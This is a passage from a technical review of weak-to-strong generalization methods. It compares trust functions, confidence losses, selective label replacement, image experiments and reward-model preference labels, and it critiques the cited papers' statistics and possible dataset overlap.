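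The README doesn't state which ARC and OpenBookQA questions the set contains, but fine-tuning data normally comes from the training questions, which the supervisors also labelled for the students. If this set does too, the trust function trained on many of the same questions it later scored, along with marks for the same supervisor's answers.

Overlap with the source data is the likely explanation for the near-perfect results, given the size of the set, its contents and the pattern of scores. The amount of data alone should have helped on SciQ and SocialIQA too. The overlap is still an inference, because Uzunoğlu and colleagues call their source data the MMLU training set and don't identify the file. A simple check would be to remove the ARC and OpenBookQA questions from the source data, train the function again and see whether the AUC falls.

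Even if the datasets overlap, memory need not explain the whole effect, since the trust functions still did better than guessing on SciQ and SocialIQA. Miao and colleagues avoided the auxiliary set because it contains so many questions from other benchmarks that it would contaminate their tests. They trained instead on questions from CommonsenseQA and RACE, or on part of MMLU's test set. Their networks still improved the models' accuracy and calibration on four unseen benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. They don't report how well the networks ranked labels, but their results suggest that some information about correctness carries over between multiple-choice datasets even when they share no questions.

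### Students in multiple choice

The table gives the students' accuracies in percent, with averages over the five datasets for multiple choice.

| Supervisor → student | Multiple choice: naive | Trust function | True labels | Chess: naive | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-1B | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 34.7 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-7B | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
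| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 10.6 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 22.1 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 33.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

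On multiple-choice tasks, the trust function beat naive training in all eight pairings and either exceeded training on true labels or came within 0.6 points of it. It is less clear how much of this would remain without the suspected overlap. The next table divides the datasets into two groups and gives the average gain over naive training, in percentage points, across the eight students.

| Training labels | ARC and OpenBookQA | SciQ and SocialIQA |
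|---|---|---|
| Filtered by log-probability | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Filtered by log-probability, five examples | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Filtered by trust function | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| True labels | 3.2 | 1.4 |

On the datasets where overlap is unlikely, the trust function still gave nearly the same gain as true labels and beat naive training in all 16 cases, which supports the method. The gain was small, though, because even true labels added little. On SocialIQA, where the OLMo2 supervisor was right only 38.5% of the time, the smallest student did slightly better after naive training than after training on true labels.

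The trust function's advantage over confidence mostly disappears in that column. It beat plain log-probability by about a point, but it beat log-probability with five worked examples by only 0.2 points on average and lost to it in five of the 16 cases. On ARC and OpenBookQA, its lead over the five-example version was 1.3 points. Most of the evidence that activations were better than a well-prompted confidence score in multiple choice therefore comes from the three datasets where the function may have trained on the target questions.

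Two students, the larger OLMo2 models on OpenBookQA, accounted for half of the trust function's total gain on those three datasets. The 13-billion-parameter student reached 78.8% accuracy with the trust function, whereas it had lost accuracy in naive training.

The researchers also filtered the labels with public reward models and verifiers, which score an answer from its text. They used the best of three such models for each dataset, but the students still scored 1.0 to 4.9 points lower than with the trust function in all eight pairings, and lower than with naive training in six.

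### Chess, and the students that stayed below the ceiling

In chess, the trust function was trained on separate puzzles, so overlap between datasets is not a concern. Students trained with it beat the naive students in all eight pairings, by an average of 4.6 points. They also beat students trained on labels filtered by log-probability in seven of the eight pairings, and their average lead across all eight was 2.0 points. The comparison with log-probability is better evidence that the activations added useful information, because log-probability was already a good filter in chess.

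But the trust function used both the supervisor's activations and thousands of true labels, while the confidence filter used neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much the activations alone helped. Those labels could instead have been used to fine-tune the supervisor further, which might have improved both its moves and its confidence scores.

The two larger OLMo2 students remained 11.7 and 13.0 points below their counterparts trained on true labels. Their recovery was 78% and 76%, but their PGR was only 52% and 50%, up from 35% and 38% with naive training.

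Poor label selection can't easily explain this shortfall. The OLMo2 trust function had an AUC of 0.93, and 93% of the labels it kept were correct, about the same as for Qwen3. With filtered labels, the two larger OLMo2 students scored about 41%, within the range of 35% to 44% for the three largest Qwen3 students. The OLMo2 students fell short because their ceilings were higher, at 53% and 55%, while the Qwen3 students roughly reached their ceilings of 36% to 40%.

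The OLMo2 students may have learned less from the selected puzzles than from random puzzles with true labels, perhaps because the filter favoured easy ones. Controls with matched difficulty and corrected labels could test this, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran them only on Qwen3 students.

### How strong is the claim of matching true labels?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a result "near-lossless" if a statistical test finds no significant difference between the trust function and true labels. By that standard, the trust function matched true labels for five of the eight multiple-choice students, did better for one and did worse for two. In chess, it matched them for one student, did better for four and did worse for three.

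The test was one-sided, and the researchers chose its direction after seeing which student had scored higher, so the p-values are half as large as they should be. Once they are doubled, none of the eight multiple-choice differences is significant at the 5% level, and the number of chess students that significantly beat true labels falls from four to three.

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equally good. In multiple choice, the differences were small enough for the description to be fair, apart from the overlap. The true-label students trained on a limited number of examples, so matching them is different from matching a student trained on all the available true labels.

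### Mathematics

The main mathematics student models trained on Omni-MATH problems and were tested on AIME. The right column shows how much of the performance gap between naive training and training on true labels the trust function closed.

| Supervisor → student | Naive | Trust function | True labels | Share of difference closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-4B | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 | 73% |
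| Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-8B | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B → Qwen3-8B | 27.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B → Qwen3-8B | 26.8 | 27.4 | 28.4 | 38% |

Recovery was 89% to 92%, but naive training already reached 73% to 85%. The trust function beat log-probability by 1.0 to 1.3 points in the first three pairings and by 0.1 in the last. About 30% of the kept labels were wrong, so losing some of the benefit of true labels is unsurprising.

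Ranking the solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, a reward model specialised in mathematics, worked about as well as the trust function. It gave 23.3% in the first pairing, better than the trust function, and 27.5% in the third, slightly worse. It has 72 billion parameters, at least nine times as many as any of the students, so it would not be available where the student is the strongest model. The trust function got similar results from a supervisor of 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

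The Llama experiment gives the clearest evidence that activations can reveal more than confidence. Students trained with either confidence filter did worse than the untrained student, but the trust function brought the student within 0.6 points of the one trained on true labels. It beat self-reported confidence by 6.8 points and log-probability by 9.8. These differences are probably too large to come from the choice of 500 test problems. The trust function achieved this even though it was trained on GSM8K and scored answers to a harder dataset.

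This result comes from only one pairing, and the filter could be very selective because it needed just 500 labels. The supervisor also had no fine-tuning on the task, and confidence filters did badly with such supervisors in multiple choice too. A trust function may have its largest advantage with these supervisors, because it uses true labels to make up for a poor confidence score.

### Choosing a cutoff

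Uzunoğlu and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing a cutoff when nobody knows how many labels to keep. The rule needs a small calibration set of target examples with true labels.

For each possible cutoff θ, take the n calibration examples that score at least θ and compute the share r of their weak labels that are wrong. Because n may be small, the true error rate could be higher than r. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, gives an upper bound:

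U(θ) = r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For a cutoff fixed in advance, the true error rate is below U with probability at least 1 − δ. The rule picks the lowest cutoff whose U is at or below the target error rate, because that cutoff keeps the most labels.

In the chess example, the calibration set had 3,000 puzzles, the target error rate was 10%, and δ was 0.1. The rule gave a cutoff of 0.895, and about 474 calibration puzzles scored at least that high. With n = 474, the added margin is √(2.30 / 948), or about 4.9 percentage points, so no more than about 5% of those labels could be wrong if the cutoff was to meet the 10% target. On a separate pool of puzzles, the cutoff kept 16.1% of the labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong.

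The formal guarantee does not cover this use, because it holds for one cutoff chosen beforehand. The rule tries up to 3,000 cutoffs and picks one that passes, and some may pass by luck. The standard correction divides δ by the number of cutoffs. With it, the lowest bound in the chess example was about 15%, so no cutoff met the 10% target.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest trying fewer cutoffs, such as 100. That would reduce the margin by only 18%, so with the same calibration puzzles the bound would still be above 12%. They also suggest choosing the cutoff on one part of the calibration data and computing the bound on another, which avoids the correction but leaves fewer labels for each step.

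Either way, the calibration examples have to come from the target task, because the bound assumes that they resemble the labels the filter will be used on. A trust function for multiple choice or mathematics can learn from another dataset, but this rule would require true labels for questions from the target task, which are supposed to lack them. The researchers report the error rate of the labels the rule selected, but they don't report training a student on them.

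## Was the student's own confidence a better guide, in text and in images?

If a supervisor doesn't know the answer, neither its outputs nor its activations can supply it. The student is more capable and may know the answer, so when it confidently disagrees with a weak label, that is evidence against the label.

A student's prediction can replace a doubtful label, whereas reweighting by answer frequency, as in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, only reduces the label's influence. The methods in this section are therefore ways to decide when the student should overrule its supervisor.

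Burns and colleagues had more success with the student's predictions than with the supervisor's confidence. A loss based on these predictions helped a lot when the student was far larger than its supervisor. In later tests with smaller models, the gains were small or inconsistent.

### How the auxiliary confidence loss works

The loss has one term for the weak label and one for the student's own prediction:

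L = (1 − α) · CE(f, w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", w is the weak label, and f̂ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss for such tasks, and it is lowest when f equals its target. The weight α controls how much the student's own prediction counts.

Training on the two terms is equivalent to training on a single target, (1 − α)w + αf̂. For example, with a weak label of 0.3, a student prediction that rounds to 1, and α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which changes a label that leaned towards "no" into a fairly confident "yes".

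The researchers set the cutoff for rounding separately for each batch of 32 examples, instead of fixing it at 0.5, so that exactly half of the predictions round to 1. In a batch of four with predictions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the 0.7 would round to 0. This prevents the student from drifting towards the same answer for every question, which would make its own predictions very easy to match. The rule assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common, as they were in these datasets. Adjusting the cutoff made little difference in most cases but helped significantly in a few.

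The weight α starts at zero and rises steadily over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This warm-up lets the student learn what the task is from the weak labels before its own predictions become targets.

Once α passes 0.5, the student's rounded prediction decides which side of 0.5 the target falls on, whatever the supervisor's label. At 0.75, the target is at least 0.75 if the prediction rounds to 1 and at most 0.25 if it rounds to 0. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 about 13% of the way through training. The labels still affect the student after that. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and this rounds to 1, a label of 1 makes the target 1, which raises the probability, and a label of 0 makes the target 0.75, which lowers it. An example whose probability keeps falling may land in the lower half of a later batch and round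 to 0.

The loss therefore does not estimate how reliable each label is. Predictions of 0.99 and 0.7 have the same effect on the target if both round to 1, and α is the same for every example. AUC and purity cannot be computed without a score for each label.

### Large gains for the largest students

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised the median PGR across the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. Tuning is unlikely to explain much of this gain, because the researchers had tuned their methods on smaller models and only eight of the datasets.

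Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with naive training. The loss also tended not to help on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels.

Burns and colleagues compared the student's answers with the supervisor's on test questions, which only indirectly shows whether the student overruled the right labels. Students trained with the loss agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the true answers more often than it matched the supervisor. A student that had simply started disagreeing more, whether or not the supervisor was right, would also have rejected many correct answers, so the student's predictions must have contained information about which labels were wrong.

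In naive training, a student often improves at first and then gets worse as it learns its supervisor's errors. The researchers also measured how much PGR a student would gain if training stopped at the best point according to the true answers, rather than at the point chosen using the weak labels. When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, naive students gained about 15 points, but students trained with the confidence loss gained only about 5, because the loss had already prevented most of the decline.

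### Variants that worked less well

One variant that Burns and colleagues tried uses the student's degree of confidence. In the "product" loss, the target is proportional to the supervisor's probability multiplied by the student's. If the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9, the products are 0.27 for "yes" and 0.07 for "no". The target for "yes" is then 0.79, which favors the student's answer. If the student gives "yes" only 0.6, the products are 0.18 and 0.28, and the target is 0.39, which favors the weak label's answer.

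This seems more sensible than overruling every label to the same degree. It beat naive training on two language tasks but did much worse than the main loss in the same preliminary experiments. Using the geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the product did not improve the results.

Other variants of the loss pushed the student's predictions away from 0.5, either by rewarding squared distance from 0.5 or by penalizing entropy. These helped when the researchers trained only a linear classifier on the model's frozen activations, but in full fine-tuning they were generally worse than the main loss. They failed when one answer was much more common than the other and nothing corrected for the imbalance. The researchers also tried rewarding students for giving the same prediction when a question was reworded, but found no improvement on the datasets they tested.

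There is some theoretical support for making students confident. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, derive an inequality of the form

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + ε,

where the misfit is the average disagreement between the two models and ε is a remainder that can be small under certain conditions. For cross-entropy, their analysis suggests that a student is more likely to outperform its supervisor when its predictions have low entropy, meaning that they are close to 0 or 1. The result concerns averages over many examples, so it doesn't imply that any particular confident prediction is right.

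Xu and colleagues also recommend adding reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the label and the prediction in the loss formula. When the label is 0.5, ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student towards 0.5, but the reverse version has no pull because its loss is the same for every prediction. For a label w, the reverse loss pulls on the student's probability in proportion to ln(w / (1 − w)), which is 0.2 when w is 0.55 and 3.9 when w is 0.98. It therefore gives more weight to labels the supervisor is more confident in, without a separate filter. Adding the reverse loss to ordinary cross-entropy consistently improved the students in their experiments.

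### When the student is confidently wrong

Suppose the right answer in the first example was "no". The weak label of 0.3 was on the correct side of 0.5, but the loss turned it into a target of 0.825. Training then moves the student further towards "yes", which makes its prediction more likely to round to 1 the next time. If the student makes a systematic error, the loss reinforces it and gives less weight to the weak labels that could have corrected it. Splitting each batch in half prevents only the extreme case where the student gives every question the same answer.

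In one experiment in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the auxiliary loss made the student less accurate than its supervisor. GPT-2 supervised the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen-14B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The supervisor was right 64.9% of the time and the naive student 65.9%, but the student trained with the auxiliary loss scored only 62.2%. The same student could reach 89.9% with true labels, so it was capable of the task. The weak labels may have been too poor to teach it the task during the warm-up, after which it trained mostly on its own mistaken predictions, but the paper does not test this explanation. With the same two models, the loss added 4.3 points on science questions.

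### The replication by EleutherAI

EleutherAI tested the auxiliary loss, which it calls the log-confidence loss, on 21 language datasets, with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The student outperformed its supervisor on all of them. The log-confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16.

EleutherAI's tests of the average improvement gave one-sided p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, which is weak evidence. If each method had been equally likely to win on each dataset, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. But EleutherAI's tests also account for the size of each difference, so some of the five losses were probably large compared with the wins. The loss function may usually help a little and occasionally do considerable harm.

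These results don't contradict those of Burns and colleagues. EleutherAI estimates that the sizes of its two models fall in the range where the original experiments also found little effect.

No other method showed signs of consistent improvement:

- An entropy penalty, which used the student's predictions without rounding them.
- A "confidence window", which trained the student only on examples it was unsure about. This is the reverse of the usual filter, and makes sense if the student has little to learn from questions it can already answer.
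- Relabelling, in which the trained student labelled its own training data and a fresh copy learned from those labels. EleutherAI did this twice in a row.
- Filters based on the student's activations. Small classifiers learned to predict the weak labels from the middle layer of the student, and EleutherAI dropped the 10% of labels that disagreed most strongly with these predictions.

The last result counts against the idea that a student's activations reveal which labels are wrong. However, these classifiers learned from the weak labels themselves, whereas Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained their trust functions on answers marked as right or wrong. EleutherAI also warns that after many rounds of relabelling, a student might settle on whatever distinction is most salient to it, even one unrelated to the task.

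EleutherAI suggests that naive training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would explain why so many different methods failed, but it would apply only to models of about this size.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found even less benefit in text. They tested the auxiliary loss in seven settings, using product reviews and medical exam questions, with students of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Students trained with it scored up to 0.6 points lower than naively trained students in six settings and 0.3 points higher in one.

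### Predicting whether the student knows the answer

The auxiliary loss lets the student overrule its supervisor on every question. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tries to restrict this to questions the student can answer:

1. Have the strong model answer questions from ARC, and use the true labels to mark its answers as right or wrong.
2. Train a classifier, built on the strong model itself, to predict from a question whether the model will answer it correctly. The paper calls this prediction P(IK), the probability that "I know".
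3. On the target task, find the questions with a P(IK) above 0.8. Replace their weak labels with the student's own answers.
4. Smooth the remaining weak labels. The new label is 90% of the old one plus 10% of a weighted average of the labels in the same batch. Questions that the student represents similarly get more weight in this average.
5. Train the student on the resulting labels while continuing to train the classifier on ARC.

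Like a trust function, this method needs true labels for another dataset. The student was Qwen-14B and the supervisor was either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of SciQ, BoolQ and CosmosQA (commonsense questions about short stories). The table gives accuracies in percent.

| Training | SciQ, GPT-2 labels | BoolQ | CosmosQA | SciQ, Qwen-1.8B labels | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
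| Supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 83.8 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| Naive | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 | 88.1 | 80.9 | 81.4 |
| Auxiliary loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 | 89.5 | 82.5 | 81.3 |
| Product loss | 81.6 | 61.0 | 73.4 | 89.4 | 82.5 | 83.0 |
| Reverse KL loss | 78.5 | 66.3 | 74.1 | 88.6 | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Selective method | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 | 90.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| True labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

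The selective method performed best in all six cases and beat naive training by 2.5 to 5.4 points. Its lead over the auxiliary loss was only 1.1 points on SciQ with either supervisor, or 11 questions on a 1,000-question test. On BoolQ with GPT-2's labels, it avoided the collapse but recovered only 15% of the gap.

Reverse KL, which is closely related to reverse cross-entropy, also beat naive training in all six cases, though sometimes by less than a point. It uses the supervisor's confidence and doesn't require true labels. The product loss did about as well as the auxiliary loss here, unlike in Burns and colleagues' preliminary experiments.

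### Most of the selective method's gain came from extra training

The paper also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using Qwen-1.8B's labels. Arranged in order, these results show what each part added.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 88.10 | 80.85 | 81.37 |
| With the classifier trained alongside, but the weak labels unchanged | 89.98 | 82.56 | 82.27 |
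| With the student's own answers where P(IK) is high | 90.23 | 83.11 | 83.12 |
| With the remaining labels smoothed | 90.60 | 83.39 | 83.85 |

About 60% of the average gain came from training the classifier, before it replaced any labels. The student and the classifier share an underlying model, so the extra training with true labels from ARC may have improved the student directly. Replacing labels with the student's answers added 0.3 to 0.9 points, and smoothing added 0.3 to 0.7. The paper describes the classifier as the most important part of the method, which fits these results, but its claim that the improved labels had a large effect seems too strong.

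Smoothing without the classifier improved on naive training by 1.8 points on SciQ and 1.4 on BoolQ, and made no difference on CosmosQA. This is surprising, because smoothing can change a label by at most 0.1 and can only reverse labels between about 0.44 and 0.56. Accuracy may vary by a point or more between training runs, in which case the smaller differences in the table mean little.

P(IK) itself worked well on some tasks. A classifier trained on ARC had an AUC of 0.89 on SciQ, 0.79 on BoolQ and 0.80 on CosmosQA. These figures measure how well the classifier separated questions the student got right from questions the student got wrong, not how well it detected wrong weak labels, since the supervisor may also be right about a question the student knows. On harder tasks it did much worse, with an AUC of 0.64 on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and 0.48 on GSM8K. An AUC of 0.48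 is no better than guessing, though the paper calls these results "decent generalization".

Each question comes with a proposed answer, and the model has to judge whether it is right. The classifier may also partly measure whether that answer is right, instead of whether the student can judge it. In the paper's examples, the three with scores above 99% all have correct proposed answers, while the three with scores of about 13% have wrong ones that sound nearly right, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. Six examples are too few to tell, and answers that sound nearly right may really be harder to judge.

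### Images: a baseline without a reliability estimate

Language models may have seen many of these test questions, or similar ones, in pretraining. To avoid this problem, Burns and colleagues ran an image experiment with DINO, a model pretrained on unlabelled images. The student was a linear classifier on DINO's frozen features, and the supervisor was AlexNet. On ImageNet, the supervisor scored 56.6% and the student 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 41.5%. With a smaller DINO model, the student scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%.

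This experiment used naive training, so it didn't test any reliability estimate, but it provides a baseline for image experiments. Jeon and colleagues later repeated it with the confidence losses added. Their supervisor scored 54.9%, the naive student 66.8% and the ceiling 74.5%. The auxiliary loss raised the student to 68.3%, averaged over ten runs, which closed about a fifth of the gap between the naive student and the ceiling.

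### The adaptive confidence loss

The auxiliary loss uses the same α for every example. *Vision Superalignment* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaced α with a weight β that changes from image to image, so that the student would rely on its own prediction when it was confident and on the supervisor's label otherwise.

The published formula does something different. Let a be the student's probability for its own first choice and b its probability for the supervisor's first choice. The formula uses exponentials of cross-entropies, but it simplifies to

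β = b / (a + b),

where β is the weight on the student's own prediction. If the student gives its own choice 0.9 and the supervisor's 0.05, β is only 0.05, so the student trains almost entirely on the label it confidently rejects. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, β rises to 0.44. It can't exceed 0.5, which it reaches when the two models agree.

Reversing the signs in the exponents would give β = a / (a + b), which matches the description in the paper. The first example would then have a weight of 0.95. The error may be only in the printed formula, not in the code. Guo and colleagues report that more and more images reached a β of exactly 0.5 during training, but this would happen with either version of the formula.

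Most of their experiments also trained the student on true labels, so they show whether a weak supervisor can add anything to those labels. The table covers the experiments that used only the supervisor's labels. CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes, and iNaturalist has photographs of thousands of species. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Naive | Auxiliary loss | Adaptive loss | True labels |
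|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNet-V1 → ResNet32×4 | 72.40 | 77.92 | 78.25 | 78.48 | 79.90 |
| | ShuffleNet-V1 → WRN-40-2 | 72.40 | 76.45 | 76.37 | 76.66 | 77.20 |
| | MobileNet-V2 → VGG13 | 66.85 | 72.13 | 72.51 | 72.93 | 75.26 |
| | MobileNet-V2 → ResNet50 | 66.85 | 73.32 | 74.48 | 74.67 | 80.43 |
| | ShuffleNet-V2 → ResNet32×4 | 74.44 | 78.27 | 78.81 | 79.04 | 79.90 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 → ViT-B | 80.36 | 82.32 | 82.38 | 82.51 | 83.53 |
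| iNaturalist | ResNet50 → ViT-B | 67.42 | 71.57 | 71.73 | 71.99 | 75.28 |

The adaptive loss beat naive training by 0.2 to 1.4 points in all seven cases, and beat the auxiliary loss by 0.1 to 0.4 points. Most of the gains were small, and the largest was in the pairing with the widest gap between the supervisor and true-label training.

If the code matches the printed formula, these gains did not come from overriding labels that conflicted with the student's confident predictions. They may have come from the images on which the models agreed. For those images, half of the target is the student's rounded prediction, which makes the target more certain than the supervisor's label alone. That would fit the theory of Xu and colleagues, who found that low-entropy predictions favour the student.

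The adaptive loss did less well when other researchers tested it. On ImageNet, Jeon and colleagues found that it beat naive training by 1.1 points, slightly less than the simpler auxiliary loss did. In all seven of their text settings, it did worse than naive training, by up to 0.8 points. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, it lost 3.1 to 4.2 points on all three tasks with GPT-2's labels, but gained on two of the three with Qwen-1.8B's.

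### Choosing a supervisor by the student's predictions

Jeon and colleagues mainly studied supervisors that label unfamiliar data. They trained AlexNet on wildlife photographs, tissue samples and satellite images, then had it label images from other camera locations, hospitals or periods. Averaged over the three datasets, the naive student scored 46.8%, and the two confidence losses added only 0.4 and 0.3 points. On the satellite images, both losses lowered accuracy.

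The paper's own method, RAVEN, uses the student's predictions to weight several supervisors. The student first trains only on images that all the supervisors label the same way. It then trains on every image, using a weighted average of the supervisors' labels. During this second stage, the weights shift towards the supervisors whose labels best match the student's predictions.

With three supervisors, weighting them equally gave an average accuracy of 49.7%, and RAVEN gave 52.0%. The most accurate supervisor usually got the highest weight, even though RAVEN set the weights without true labels. The student's predictions were therefore a useful guide to which supervisor to trust.

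The student's confidence was less useful for judging single labels than for comparing supervisors. Jeon and colleagues also tried a separate set of weights for each image, which did worse than one weight per supervisor. They suspect that such weights are hard to optimise. Comparing supervisors is also easier over thousands of images, where the student's own mistakes partly cancel out, than on a single image.

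The benefit depended on the unfamiliar data, which made the supervisors differ more in accuracy. On ordinary ImageNet images, RAVEN with three supervisors scored 67.9%, slightly below the auxiliary loss with one supervisor.

### Images with misleading backgrounds

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) tested a filter based directly on the student's confidence. A spurious correlation is a link between the right answer and an irrelevant feature. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A model that relies on the background can do well but gets the exceptions wrong.

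The method adds a second round of training:

1. Train the student on all the weak labels.
2. Compute the entropy of the student's prediction for each image, and keep a fixed share of the images with the lowest entropy.
3. Train the student again on the weak labels of these images, using a loss called generalized cross-entropy.

The entropy doesn't depend on the weak label, so the filter can keep an image whose label the student confidently rejects. The loss in the third step reduces the harm from such labels:

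L = (1 − p^q) / q

Here p is the student's probability for the weak label, and q is a number between 0 and 1. This loss multiplies each label's cross-entropy gradient by p^q. If q is 0.5, a label the student gives a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its gradient, and one given 0.04 keeps 20%. The student's confidence therefore determines both which images remain and how much each label counts. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on its own and found no improvement.

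Besides Waterbirds, the datasets were BFFHQ (faces in which age and gender are correlated), ImageNet-9 (objects on typical backgrounds), and BG-COCO (cats and dogs placed indoors or outdoors). Liu and colleagues chose two difficult situations. In one, exceptions to these patterns were rare or absent in the student's training images but common in the supervisor's. The other was the reverse. Their theory and experiments had shown that the student's advantage over its supervisor tends to shrink as the difference between the shares of exceptions in the two training sets grows.

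The second round raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. (A relative improvement of 7% would take a student from 80% to 85.6%.)

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each part by repeating the second round without the filter, and again with ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives each part's contribution in percentage points of average accuracy.

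| Dataset | Filter, exceptions rare for the student | Filter, exceptions rare for the supervisor | Loss, exceptions rare for the student | Loss, exceptions rare for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| BFFHQ | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| BG-COCO | 5.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-9 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This comparison is the clearest evidence that filtering by the student's confidence can help. Both students had a second round of training, and the one that used filtering trained on fewer images, so the gain didn't come from extra training or extra data.

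It is less clear that the filter worked by identifying correct labels, because Liu and colleagues report neither its purity nor its AUC. When exceptions were rare in the supervisor's data, the filter removed a disproportionate share of them from the student's data. The supervisor had probably mislabelled many of these images, so removing them may well have raised label accuracy, but the filter could have done this by dropping an unusual type of picture rather than by identifying correct labels. The student did not become worse at that type of picture. On the three datasets with a clearly defined worst group, the filter raised accuracy on that group by 3.7 to 8.6 points in this situation.

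## Which estimates worked for preference judgments and reward models?

A supervisor that judges which of two replies is better usually scores each reply, and the difference between the scores can serve as a confidence estimate. Only a few experiments have tested this estimate. Their "true" labels are also opinions, a problem that rarely arises in chess or mathematics.

### From two scores to a probability

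A reward model reads a prompt and a reply and outputs one number, which should be higher for replies that people prefer. Developers use such models to train chatbots. To compare replies A and B, the model scores each one separately, and the sigmoid function turns the difference into a probability:

P(A is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2.3 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. If B had scored 2.1, the difference would be 0.2 and the probability about 0.55. Scores of 12.3 and 10.8 would also give 0.82, because only the difference matters.

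The size of the difference between two replies' scores can indicate confidence because of the way reward models are trained. The training loss for a comparison is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the reply the person chose. If the model gives one reply a probability of 0.82, the loss is 0.2 if the person chose that reply and 1.7 if they chose the other. With a probability of 0.55, the losses are 0.6 and 0.8. Large differences therefore lower the average loss only on the kinds of pairs the model usually gets right. This may not hold on unfamiliar data, or for a model that has overfitted a small training set.

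### What counts as a correct preference?

Suppose 70% of people would prefer reply A, and the dataset records the choice of one person picked at random. A supervisor that always picks the more popular reply will be marked wrong on 30% of such pairs. A probability of 0.7 would be correct here, because it reflects disagreement between people rather than the supervisor's ignorance. A filter that drops this pair removes a contested question rather than a mistake.

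Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies. Labels from their supervisor, OPT-125M, matched the human choice on 60.6% of pairs. On the other pairs, a large separate reward model scored the supervisor's choice higher 44.3% of the time, so by that measure the human labels were only slightly better.

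Many of the pairs on which the supervisor and the human disagreed seem to have been close calls. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 to judge each of 100 such pairs ten times, and its more common answer made up 66% of its answers on average, compared with about 62% for ten coin tosses. On pairs where the supervisor and the human agreed, the average was 84%.

### The low baseline for reward models

Burns and colleagues used the supervisor's sigmoid probabilities as weak labels for ChatGPT preference data. Naive training usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor and student were fairly close in compute. The labels already included the supervisor's confidence, so a lack of confidence information can't explain the poor result.

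Random disagreement between raters doesn't explain it either, at least not by adding noise to the test labels. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, which gives a PGR of 50%. If 20% of the test labels are flipped at random, the measured accuracies become 62%, 65% and 68%, and the PGR is still 50%. The noise does make the PGR less precise, because it narrows the measured gap between supervisor and ceiling.

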